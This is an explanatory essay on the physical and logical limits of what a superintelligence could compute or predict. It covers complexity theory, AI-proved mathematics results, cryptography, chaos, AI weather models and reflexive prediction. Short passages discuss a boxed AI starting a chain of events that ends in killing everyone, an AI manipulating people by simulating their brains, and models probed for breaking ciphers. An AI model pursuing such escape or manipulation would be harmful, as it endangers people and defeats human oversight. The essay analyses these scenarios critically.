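Physics limits how many cases anything can check. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if all its energy goes into computing. That is about 1.6 × 10⁵⁸ operations a year, or 2¹⁹³. At one operation per case, the kilogram would need about 10³² years to check every assignment of 300 true-or-false variables, since there are 2³⁰⁰ of them. A computer with the mass of the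 Sun would need roughly 65 years, and ten extra variables would multiply that by 1,024. Computing also takes energy. By Landauer's limit, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that erased a bit with each of 2¹⁹³ operations would use about 3,000 years of the Sun's output.

These figures rule out trying every case, but other methods may still find the answer. In mid-2026, the best general algorithm for 3-SAT took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables, ignoring minor factors. For 300 variables that is about 2¹¹⁶ steps, which Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could finish in a tiny fraction of a second. In a year, it could solve problems with about 500 variables, compared with 193 by brute force. The better algorithm therefore helps far more than using a computer as heavy as the Sun, although the number of steps still grows exponentially.

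### Why people solve "intractable" problems every day

Some sceptics use complexity theory to argue that even superhuman AI would not achieve much. The writer Ramez Naam reasoned that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get larger. A smarter machine would then solve only slightly larger problems than people do, presumably for slightly larger rewards. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, splits this argument into steps and disputes nearly all of them.

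The theorems mostly concern worst cases, which may be rare in practice. Gwern cites planning software that solved a problem with almost 20 million true-or-false variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate it into that form. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is also intractable in the worst case, yet people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. Accepting a nearly optimal route allows much larger problems, and by 2007 people had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

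People can also make the problem easier, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way. Two agents that face the same exponential growth can still differ enormously in speed, because complexity classes don't account for hardware or the quality of the code.

Naam's argument also depends on small advantages having small effects, but in competition they often have large ones. Gwern's example is a hypothetical match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak and the best chess program of 2016. Their ratings implied that the program would win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

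Gwern's reply rebuts the claim that AI must be weak, but it does little to support the claim that AI could work out almost everything. To win, a chess program only has to play better than its opponent, not perfectly. Gwern accepts that complexity theory shows that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. How well the reply works also depends on whether a nearly right answer is useful. A delivery company loses almost nothing if its route is 0.05% too long, but a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true can't use a nearly right answer.

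### What mathematicians had missed

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of how much people overlook, because the answers usually follow from axioms they already accept. AI settled many such problems in 2026. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a model made by his employer, the AI company Anthropic, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

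The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for cases that disprove a conjecture. At the time of the analysis, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, and OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers.

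Some of these answers were remarkably cheap, though the fluid-flow proof took roughly 10,000 AI agents and cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A month later, the 372 results each took about three hours on average, using the computing power that OpenAI gives its top subscribers. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems that it solved in the summer, but the programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no figure for unsuccessful attempts.

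Human mathematicians were therefore far from the limit of what they could have deduced. Research communities had spent years on some of these problems, and a machine solved them in an afternoon without any new observations. This is strong evidence that there is room to improve on human performance in pure reasoning, but much weaker evidence about questions where the data are missing.

The October model tried about 4,000 problems and failed on roughly nine in ten. These failures do not show where the limit is, since the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved after that release and was solved six weeks later.

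### Limits that fell and limits that held

AI also changed what people know about the limits themselves. Many results in computer science rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as cⁿ for some c above 1. Better algorithms might reduce the 1.307 to 1.1 or 1.01, but not below c. Researchers had good reason to be careful with such beliefs. *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems” (2026)* describes how new algorithms for one classic problem after another undermined the old assumption that nobody could improve on brute force.

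The hypothesis turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on 16 October without human input, and the proof has a Lean version. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm ten days later. Genewein and colleagues mention both as candidate refutations. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses a result strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

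Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves any work. On every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, it is just an exhaustive search. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit. In October, an Anthropic model helped disprove another supposed limit by supplying the key idea for a faster way to tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For half a century, researchers had conjectured that this takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The new method takes about n^1.9992, which for a billion numbers would save less than 2% of the work, even with no overheads. Disproving a supposed limit may therefore make no difference to what anyone can compute.

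Other results confirmed limits. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that for certain sets of equations, even when 99% can be satisfied at once, finding an assignment that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP. Aaronson explains that, as a result, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is also NP-hard for many optimisation problems. So unless P equals NP, approximation has limits too, at least in the worst case.

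On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Calculating either one directly for a 20 × 20 grid requires adding up more than 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps, because its minus signs allow cancellations. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that if a procedure uses only additions and multiplications, the number of steps it needs to calculate the permanent of an n × n grid must grow faster than every fixed power of n. The proven minimum is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

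This limit applies to every possible intelligence, including the AIs that proved it, but there are ways around it. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, notes that a computer could still use some trick that works directly on the bits of the numbers. If none of the numbers is negative, a 2004 algorithm by Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda can also quickly estimate the permanent to any chosen accuracy.

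P versus NP remains open. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Either answer might change less than people expect. A proof that P = NP could come with an algorithm as useless in practice as the one Szeider examined, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule out any of Gwern's ways around worst cases.

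### Secrets that follow from public information

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI and other advances have already provided most of the benefits people once expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbreakable. Codes are an unusually clear test of what an intellect could deduce. Their designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases and have no useful approximate answer, so a key with one wrong digit normally reveals nothing.

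In many encryption systems, the secret key follows logically from public information. A user of the RSA cipher publishes a number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who found the primes could read the user's messages. A logically omniscient spy would know the primes immediately.

By contrast, even unlimited intelligence could not break a one-time pad, in which the sender combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Suppose the message is a single bit, where 1 means "attack" and 0 means "wait", and the key is a coin toss. If the key is 0, the sender transmits the bit unchanged, and if it is 1, the sender flips it. A spy who thinks an attack is 70% likely intercepts a 0. An attack would produce this with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and a decision to wait would produce it with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The chance of an attack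 is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), which is still 70%. The intercepted bit therefore contains no information about the message. Longer messages work the same way, except that the spy may learn their length.

One-time pads are inconvenient because both parties need a long secret key in advance, so everyday encryption uses short keys. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. But nobody has proved that an attacker has to do that. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that a cipher is safe, since it would show only that some cases are hard, and a cipher is safe only if almost every key is hard to find.

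Confidence in ordinary ciphers therefore rests partly on the failure of many clever people to break them, and the mathematics results of 2026 make that failure less reassuring. Willison reports that Anthropic used a Claude model to find cryptographic weaknesses that summer, after spending $100,000 on computation. Aaronson noticed that cryptography was conspicuously absent from OpenAI's October release, and heard that AI companies had quietly begun to investigate whether their newest models could break important systems.

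An attacker may not need to break the cipher. Gwern points to Edward Snowden's leaks, which showed the US National Security Agency intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys. A superintelligence could do the same. If a message were encrypted with a properly used one-time pad, a superintelligence could learn its contents only by getting the key or the original text.

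## How far ahead can physical systems be predicted?

Even a forecaster who knows almost everything about a chaotic system's present state, such as the Senior Apprentice in Frigg and colleagues' story, can fail to predict its future. How soon small errors in her knowledge of that state ruin a forecast depends on how fast they grow. Scientists can calculate this growth rate for simple systems and estimate it for some complicated ones.

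### Why better measurement gains so little

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which means that they multiply by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Physicists write the growth rate as λ and call it the Lyapunov exponent. The prediction horizon is the time it takes for errors to swamp the forecast. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula. Leaving out a constant, it is

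T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

Suppose errors double every day, so that λ is ln 2, or about 0.693 per day, and a forecast stays useful until its error has grown 1,000-fold. The horizon is then ln(1,000) / 0.693, or about 10 days. Instruments 1,000 times more accurate would extend it to about 20 days, and a million times more accurate to about 30. To predict an object's position a year ahead to within a kilometre, a forecaster would have to measure it now to within about 10⁻¹⁰⁷ metres, whereas a proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres wide.

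Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. A superintelligence might design far better instruments than people can, but in this example each additional ten days of prediction would require another thousandfold improvement.

Ganguly also sketches an argument, based partly on Turing's theorem, that no program could work out its own prediction horizon for every chaotic system, though a program might do so for particular ones.

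### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculated the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

If two possible paths for the ball are parallel and a tiny distance d apart, they meet the first disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at those points differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2dL/R apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

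Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom:

| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 0.00001 mm |
| 6 | 0.002 mm |
| 9 | 0.2 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk would miss it. Measuring the ball 1,000 times more accurately would add only about four bounces, because ln(1,000) / ln(5) is 4.3.

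An ordinary camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of about three bounces. A superintelligence that could measure to the width of an atom, which is a million times more precise, could predict four times as many.

Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reducing the initial error to zero. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precise its momentum must be, so a player who fixed the ball's position too precisely would lose control of its direction. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre a second, the principle allows an error at the first disk as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. That is ten million times smaller than Heninger's minimum of about the width of an atom, which is too large for something as heavy as a pinball. Heat probably sets a higher minimum in practice, since the atoms in the ball and the disks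 constantly jiggle. But even an error of 10⁻¹⁷ metres would extend the horizon only from 12 bounces to 22, so Heninger's conclusion still holds.

Quantum mechanics would not improve the forecast. Heninger explains that the ball's wave packet, roughly the region in which an observer might find it, widens at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. Within another bounce or two it spreads across the whole board, and the theory then gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. Physicists disagree about whether some deeper fact determines where the ball turns up, but they know of no measurement that would let a forecaster find out beforehand.

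Even a perfect measurement of the ball would not be enough, because the rest of the universe also acts on it. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) recounts the physicist Michael Berry's argument that a forecast of the paths of gas molecules would fail after about 50 collisions if it left out the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. A molecule of air travels well over a hundred times its own width between collisions, so errors in its predicted path grow much faster than errors in a pinball's. If an error grows a hundredfold per collision, 50 collisions multiply it by 10¹⁰⁰. For billiard balls, the gravity of people standing near the table is enough to spoil a forecast after six or seven collisions, and because nothing blocks gravity, the forecaster would have to know where everyone was standing.

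### From pinball to a limit on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson turn this into a general argument. Every forecast begins with some error because instruments have limited precision, computers round their numbers, and scientists have tested each theory only under certain conditions. Outside forces, heat and quantum effects add more. A superintelligence could reduce some of these errors, but chaos would amplify the rest until the outcome became unpredictable. The argument is a reply to Laplace. Exact knowledge of the present might allow exact prediction of the future, but nearly exact knowledge of a chaotic system allows nearly exact prediction only for a limited time.

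AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses chaos to argue against a story people sometimes tell about advanced AI. In the story, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. AI Impacts calls the idea ridiculous, because some event in the chain would depend on a chaotic system. The objection is strong against a plan in which the AI speaks once and can't intervene again, but much weaker against an AI that can watch what happens and adjust.

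The physics in Heninger and Johnson's argument is sound, but the inference from poor prediction to poor performance is weaker. As Heninger notes, professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the board and score mostly by catching the ball and aiming it at ramps. Unpredictability therefore limits an agent's performance only when the agent cannot avoid or control the chaos.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

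The weather is the best-studied case, because forecasters can check their predictions every day. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar forecasting limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The limit was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

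In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit on prediction is absolute. In the pinball calculation, better measurements always extend the horizon, if only a little. But the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the smaller ones grow faster. A forecaster who removes the errors at one scale is left with faster-growing errors at the next scale down. Suppose the first improvement in measurement adds four days to the forecast, the next two, the next one, and so on. The total gain never reaches eight days, however many improvements follow. Many researchers reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit.

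Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe how the butterfly effect works in modern simulations. A tiny disturbance grows extremely fast where moist air rises and forms storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours it completely changes the cloud pattern. Waves and outflowing air then carry these changes outward. The changes eventually spread to whole weather systems, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest patterns on the planet.

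Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, a criticism he later acknowledged. Vonich and Hakim summarise estimates from more realistic models. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that making the initial errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random errors, and these averages keep some skill for up to about 23 days. Heninger and Johnson's statement that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days is therefore too strong, at least for broad patterns.

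These figures all depend on models, because nobody can observe the limit directly. Selz and Craig (2023) point out that doing so would require making an exact copy of the Earth, disturbing the copy slightly, and comparing what happened on each.

### AI weather models that lack a butterfly effect

Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for the movement of air. Most AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. By 2023 some were slightly more accurate than the leading traditional program, which raised the question of whether they had the same limit on how far ahead they could forecast.

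Selz and Craig tested an AI weather model, Pangu-Weather, against a traditional model, ICON. They ran each model several times from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather measurements. In ICON, the differences grew explosively for the first few hours and then more slowly, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly from the start. After three days, a measure of the differences between Pangu-Weather's runs was about 100,000 times too small. Anyone who used Pangu-Weather to find how far ahead weather can be predicted would have wrongly concluded that there was no limit.

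Newer models have not solved the problem. Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two of them it vanished when the model ran on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, but the models did poorly at reproducing the fast initial growth at small scales.

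The missing butterfly effect may partly explain why AI models forecast so well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grew rapidly, much like the butterfly effect, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse data let a model learn the average influence of small, fast motions without also learning how those motions amplify errors.

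Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but AI models have done it with about 40 years. The researchers had assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another. The atmosphere still has its own limit on predictability, but this case is a reason to be wary of confident claims that something is impossible.

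Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run backwards in time. Laplace's intellect would have known the past as fully as the future, but friction and mixing in the atmosphere smooth out differences between earlier states, so running the physical equations in reverse makes tiny errors grow rapidly. An AI model still reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecast. A superintelligence might therefore recover more of the past than it could by reversing the equations, though less than it could predict of the future.

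For now, the missing butterfly effect matters little for everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather's errors grow fairly realistically when they start at the size of today's measurement errors. On average, the small, fast-growing errors would dominate only once the initial uncertainty fell to 10–20% of its 2023 level. Until then, better measurements should keep improving forecasts.

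### Thirty days of skill in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. They ran a forecast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment and compared it with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting estimate would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates.

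They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. Ten days ahead, the average error fell by 86%, and every case improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting state to fit up to 32 days of weather. These runs remained useful for 27.5 days on average and kept some detectable skill for 33.

This method cannot yet forecast the weather, because it finds the right starting state for 1 March by using records of the weather throughout March. Similarly, filming a pinball game and then searching for the launch that best reproduced the ball's path would not tell a player where the next ball would go. Vonich and Hakim say nobody knows whether such starting states can be found in real time. GraphCast's grid was also too coarse to represent individual storms, so the result applies only to large weather patterns.

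The experiment may still be evidence about the atmosphere, because if errors in clouds destroy all predictability within two weeks, no forecast should be able to track the real weather for a month, whatever its starting state. Vonich and Hakim therefore suggested that small-scale errors may only weakly affect the largest patterns, and that the atmosphere may be predictable further ahead than scientists thought.

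Another explanation is that the adjusted starting states compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather. The error in four-day forecasts fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Part of the gap arose because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

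A follow-up made the second explanation more likely. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast to fit each stretch of weather. With 90,112 adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's size, they cut the error at ten days by 86%, the same as in the original study. A separate adjustment for each day did even better, reducing the error over the full ten days by 87%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state.

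A better fit to past weather is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it. Researchers with enough freedom to adjust a model can match past events without learning anything that would help them forecast the next month. Vonich and Hakim now say the new results make it less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit on prediction.

They also tried keeping only the changes to the starting state that improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts as well. This raised Pangu-Weather's average improvement from 14% to 21%, which suggests that some of the changes corrected real errors in the estimate of the atmosphere. But this test also used the later weather to decide which changes to keep.

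A superintelligence with much better instruments could probably predict day-to-day weather about two weeks ahead, and perhaps somewhat further for large patterns. It is still unknown whether a month is possible. Nothing in these studies suggests that it could predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next summer.

### What chaos leaves predictable

Beyond the point where it can predict the weather on a particular day, a superintelligent AI could still estimate the chance of rain from long-run averages, which are often all that anyone needs. A gauge can measure the pressure in a tyre even though nobody can follow each molecule. Similarly, July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though the weather on any one day in July is unknown. For a date many months away, it is very hard to improve on the historical chance of rain, adjusted for slow changes such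 as global warming.

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. But some systems can settle into quite different long-term patterns depending on how they start, and in others the averages drift unpredictably. In these cases, a forecaster may be unable to give even reliable odds.

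How far ahead a system can be predicted also depends on how fast it changes. The planets, which inspired Laplace's confidence, are chaotic. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow roughly threefold every five million years, which makes those positions unpredictable over hundreds of millions of years. Astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead. AI Impacts estimates that if the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle is chaotic at all, errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including the speed at which rock breaks and the difficulty of measuring conditions inside a fault, which better sensors might reduce. Volcanoes usually give some warning before they erupt.

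Many other systems are not chaotic in ways that matter for prediction. Engineers can calculate how much a bridge will bend under a lorry, because a small error in the lorry's weight leads to a small error in the answer. In such cases, better measurements make predictions correspondingly more accurate, and a superintelligence could be almost as certain as it wanted to be.

### Are brains chaotic?

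Chaos would matter most for arguments about AI if it made human behaviour unpredictable, but the evidence that it does is incomplete. According to AI Impacts, individual neurons, small networks of neurons and networks in sense organs can all behave either chaotically or non-chaotically, depending on their surroundings and on what stimulates them. Recordings of electrical activity across the whole brain look unpredictable, but except in a few cases, such as epileptic seizures, researchers can't tell whether the cause is chaos or random noise.

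Where neurons are chaotic, errors in predicting their activity typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that even the best physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's activity within a second. The horizon formula gives a slightly longer time. If errors grew by this factor every half-second, a copy that began with errors a millionth of the tolerated size would stay close for about seven seconds, because errors take about 14 half-seconds to grow a millionfold (ln(1,000,000) ≈ 14). Still, nobody could use such a copy to predict what the original's neurons would be doing the next day.

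Behaviour can be predictable even when the neurons producing it are not. Someone asked for their name today and again tomorrow will give the same answer, although the exact pattern of firing in their brain will be different. AI Impacts accepts that some parts of the brain may not be chaotic when they produce a given behaviour, and that chaotic activity may have stable averages. People also predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in each other's position, without simulating any neurons.

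It is not known whether tiny disturbances in the brain grow until they change what someone does, or average out along the way. If a chain of chaotic processes runs from molecules to neurons to decisions, some choices may be unpredictable in principle. If one level in that chain is stable, a simpler model that ignores everything below it could work. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but acknowledge this is unproven. AI Impacts adds an evolutionary argument that chaos would be less common in brains if it did nothing useful. This is suggestive at best, since a trait can persist merely because it does little harm.

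If they are right, an AI could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of sentences on an exact simulation of that person's brain and choosing the one that worked. It could still use the cruder methods people use on each other, and it might be much better at them. AI Impacts suspected that even the best use of such methods would have fairly limited power, but had not yet checked this against evidence of what human brainwashing can achieve.

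## Can a predictor foresee a world that reacts to it?

A weather forecast has almost no effect on the weather, but a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure if customers who hear it rush to withdraw their money. A prediction that changes the event it is about is called reflexive. The bank forecast is self-fulfilling, while a warning of heavy traffic that persuades drivers to take another road is self-defeating. Better instruments and faster computers may not solve the problem, because the predictor is part of the world it predicts.

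### Doing the opposite

Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a simple case in which a superintelligent predictor must predict which of two bulbs on a box, one red and one blue, will light up at noon. The universe is fully deterministic, and the predictor has unlimited computing power and knows every law of physics and exactly how the box works. At 11:59 the predictor must record its prediction by pressing a red or a blue button. A circuit in the box detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb, so the recorded prediction is always wrong.

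The predictor fails even though it understands the box perfectly. It knows that if it presses blue, the red bulb will light up, and it could write "red" on a hidden piece of paper and be right. It just can't give the right answer in a place where the box can react to it. (The program D in the proof of Turing's halting theorem works in much the same way.)

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) thought that even secret predictions could fail. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, he considered people whose main aim is to avoid being predicted, as often happens in cards, business and war. If such a person has all the data the predictor is using and enough computing power, they can work out the secret prediction and then do something else. Scriven concluded that nobody could rationally predict this person's choice at all. He thought this was a more serious limit than having to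 keep a prediction secret, because a secret prediction can still be made.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied in 1966 that this argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations, even though the amount each has to do depends on the other. Suppose the avoider can calculate for one hour, and the predictor needs two hours to predict the result. The avoider would need at least two hours to duplicate the predictor's work, but a predictor facing a two-hour avoider might need four. They may never both have enough time. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds, and if the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. So for any predictor or avoider, there could be an opponent powerful enough to defeat it.

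This favours a superintelligence that makes secret predictions about people, since no unaided person could duplicate its calculations. But its advantage in speed disappears if it has to announce a prediction while those people still have time to react. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, make this point by fixing when the predictor must reveal its answer. They add that Laplace's demon wouldn't have this problem, because it is outside the universe and nothing inside could react to its forecast. A predictor inside the universe can sometimes come close to this position. For example, an astronomer's calculations have no noticeable effect on Jupiter's orbit.

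Philosophers disagree about what such cases imply for determinism. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) rejects the conclusion that a deterministic universe is fundamentally unpredictable. A more pressing problem for a forecaster is that using a secret prediction can reveal it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident and may drive more carefully. Scriven therefore advised anyone with a hidden source of good predictions to save it until there is a lot to gain, because opponents will adapt once they notice it. A superintelligence with watchful opponents would also have to choose between using its predictions and keeping them hidden.

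### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute developed a general mathematical theory of predictors that are part of the world. His first long account was *Physical limits of inference* (2007), and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a simpler version.

Wolpert starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history, an inference device has a set-up and a conclusion. The set-up includes the question the device is answering and the state of its instruments, and the conclusion is its yes-or-no answer. A scientist with a telescope counts as a device, and so does a computer that forecasts the weather. To infer whether the sky will be cloudy at noon, a device needs one set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?"

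His first theorem is that every device has something it cannot infer. Someone could ask the device whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". Building a second device to handle the questions the first gets wrong doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device, which must also give a final answer.

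The second theorem concerns two devices that try to infer each other. Suppose someone asks Bob, "Is Alice answering yes?" and asks Alice, "Is Bob answering no?" There are four possible outcomes:

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Is Bob right? | Is Alice right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Either Bob or Alice is always wrong on this pair of questions, so they cannot both be sure of answering every question about each other correctly. The theorem requires Bob and Alice to be independent, meaning that no set-up of one rules out any set-up of the other. Otherwise, the pair of questions might never come up. The theorem implies that in any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others. Marshall (2018), in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, reports that Wolpert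 jokingly calls a related result "the monotheism theorem", because it allows a universe to contain one device with maximal knowledge but not two.

The proofs rely on almost no assumptions about physics. They don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and they would still hold if the universe had only finitely many possible states or the devices could compute things no ordinary computer can. They also apply to observation, memory and control. Even a device that answers after the event cannot be sure of being right about everything, because it might have to report its own answer.

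However, the theorems only rule out guaranteed correctness. When Wolpert added probabilities, he found that two independent devices could each infer the other with accuracy as close to perfect as one likes, provided the awkward combinations of set-ups are rare enough. A stronger limit applies if the set-ups are also statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. For example, if two equally good devices each have two equally likely set-ups, each can be right about the other at most 75% of the time, averaged over the two possible questions.

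The first theorem rules out strict omniscience for anything inside the universe, but it limits effective omniscience very little, because an AI loses nothing of practical value if it can't say whether it is about to answer "no". The second theorem could matter more, because an AI might need to know what a rival AI will conclude.

### Public forecasts that come true

A forecaster can often allow for the effect of its own announcement if its audience isn't trying to prove the forecast wrong. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election polls.

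Suppose a city may run short of petrol, and the share of drivers who fill up early is

0.2 + 0.5 × forecast.

Suppose 20% of drivers fill up early when nobody publishes a forecast, so a secret forecast of 20% is correct. A public forecast makes some drivers worry about the others, which adds half the forecast percentage to the share who fill up early. Announcing 20% therefore leads to 30%, and announcing 30% leads to 35%. The correct public forecast is 40%, twice the correct secret one, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

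Such a forecast exists whenever the actual share responds to the announced figure without any jumps. If the announced figure is 0%, the actual share must be at least as high, and if it is 100%, the actual share can't be higher. As the announced figure rises gradually from 0% to 100%, the two must therefore be equal at some point. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

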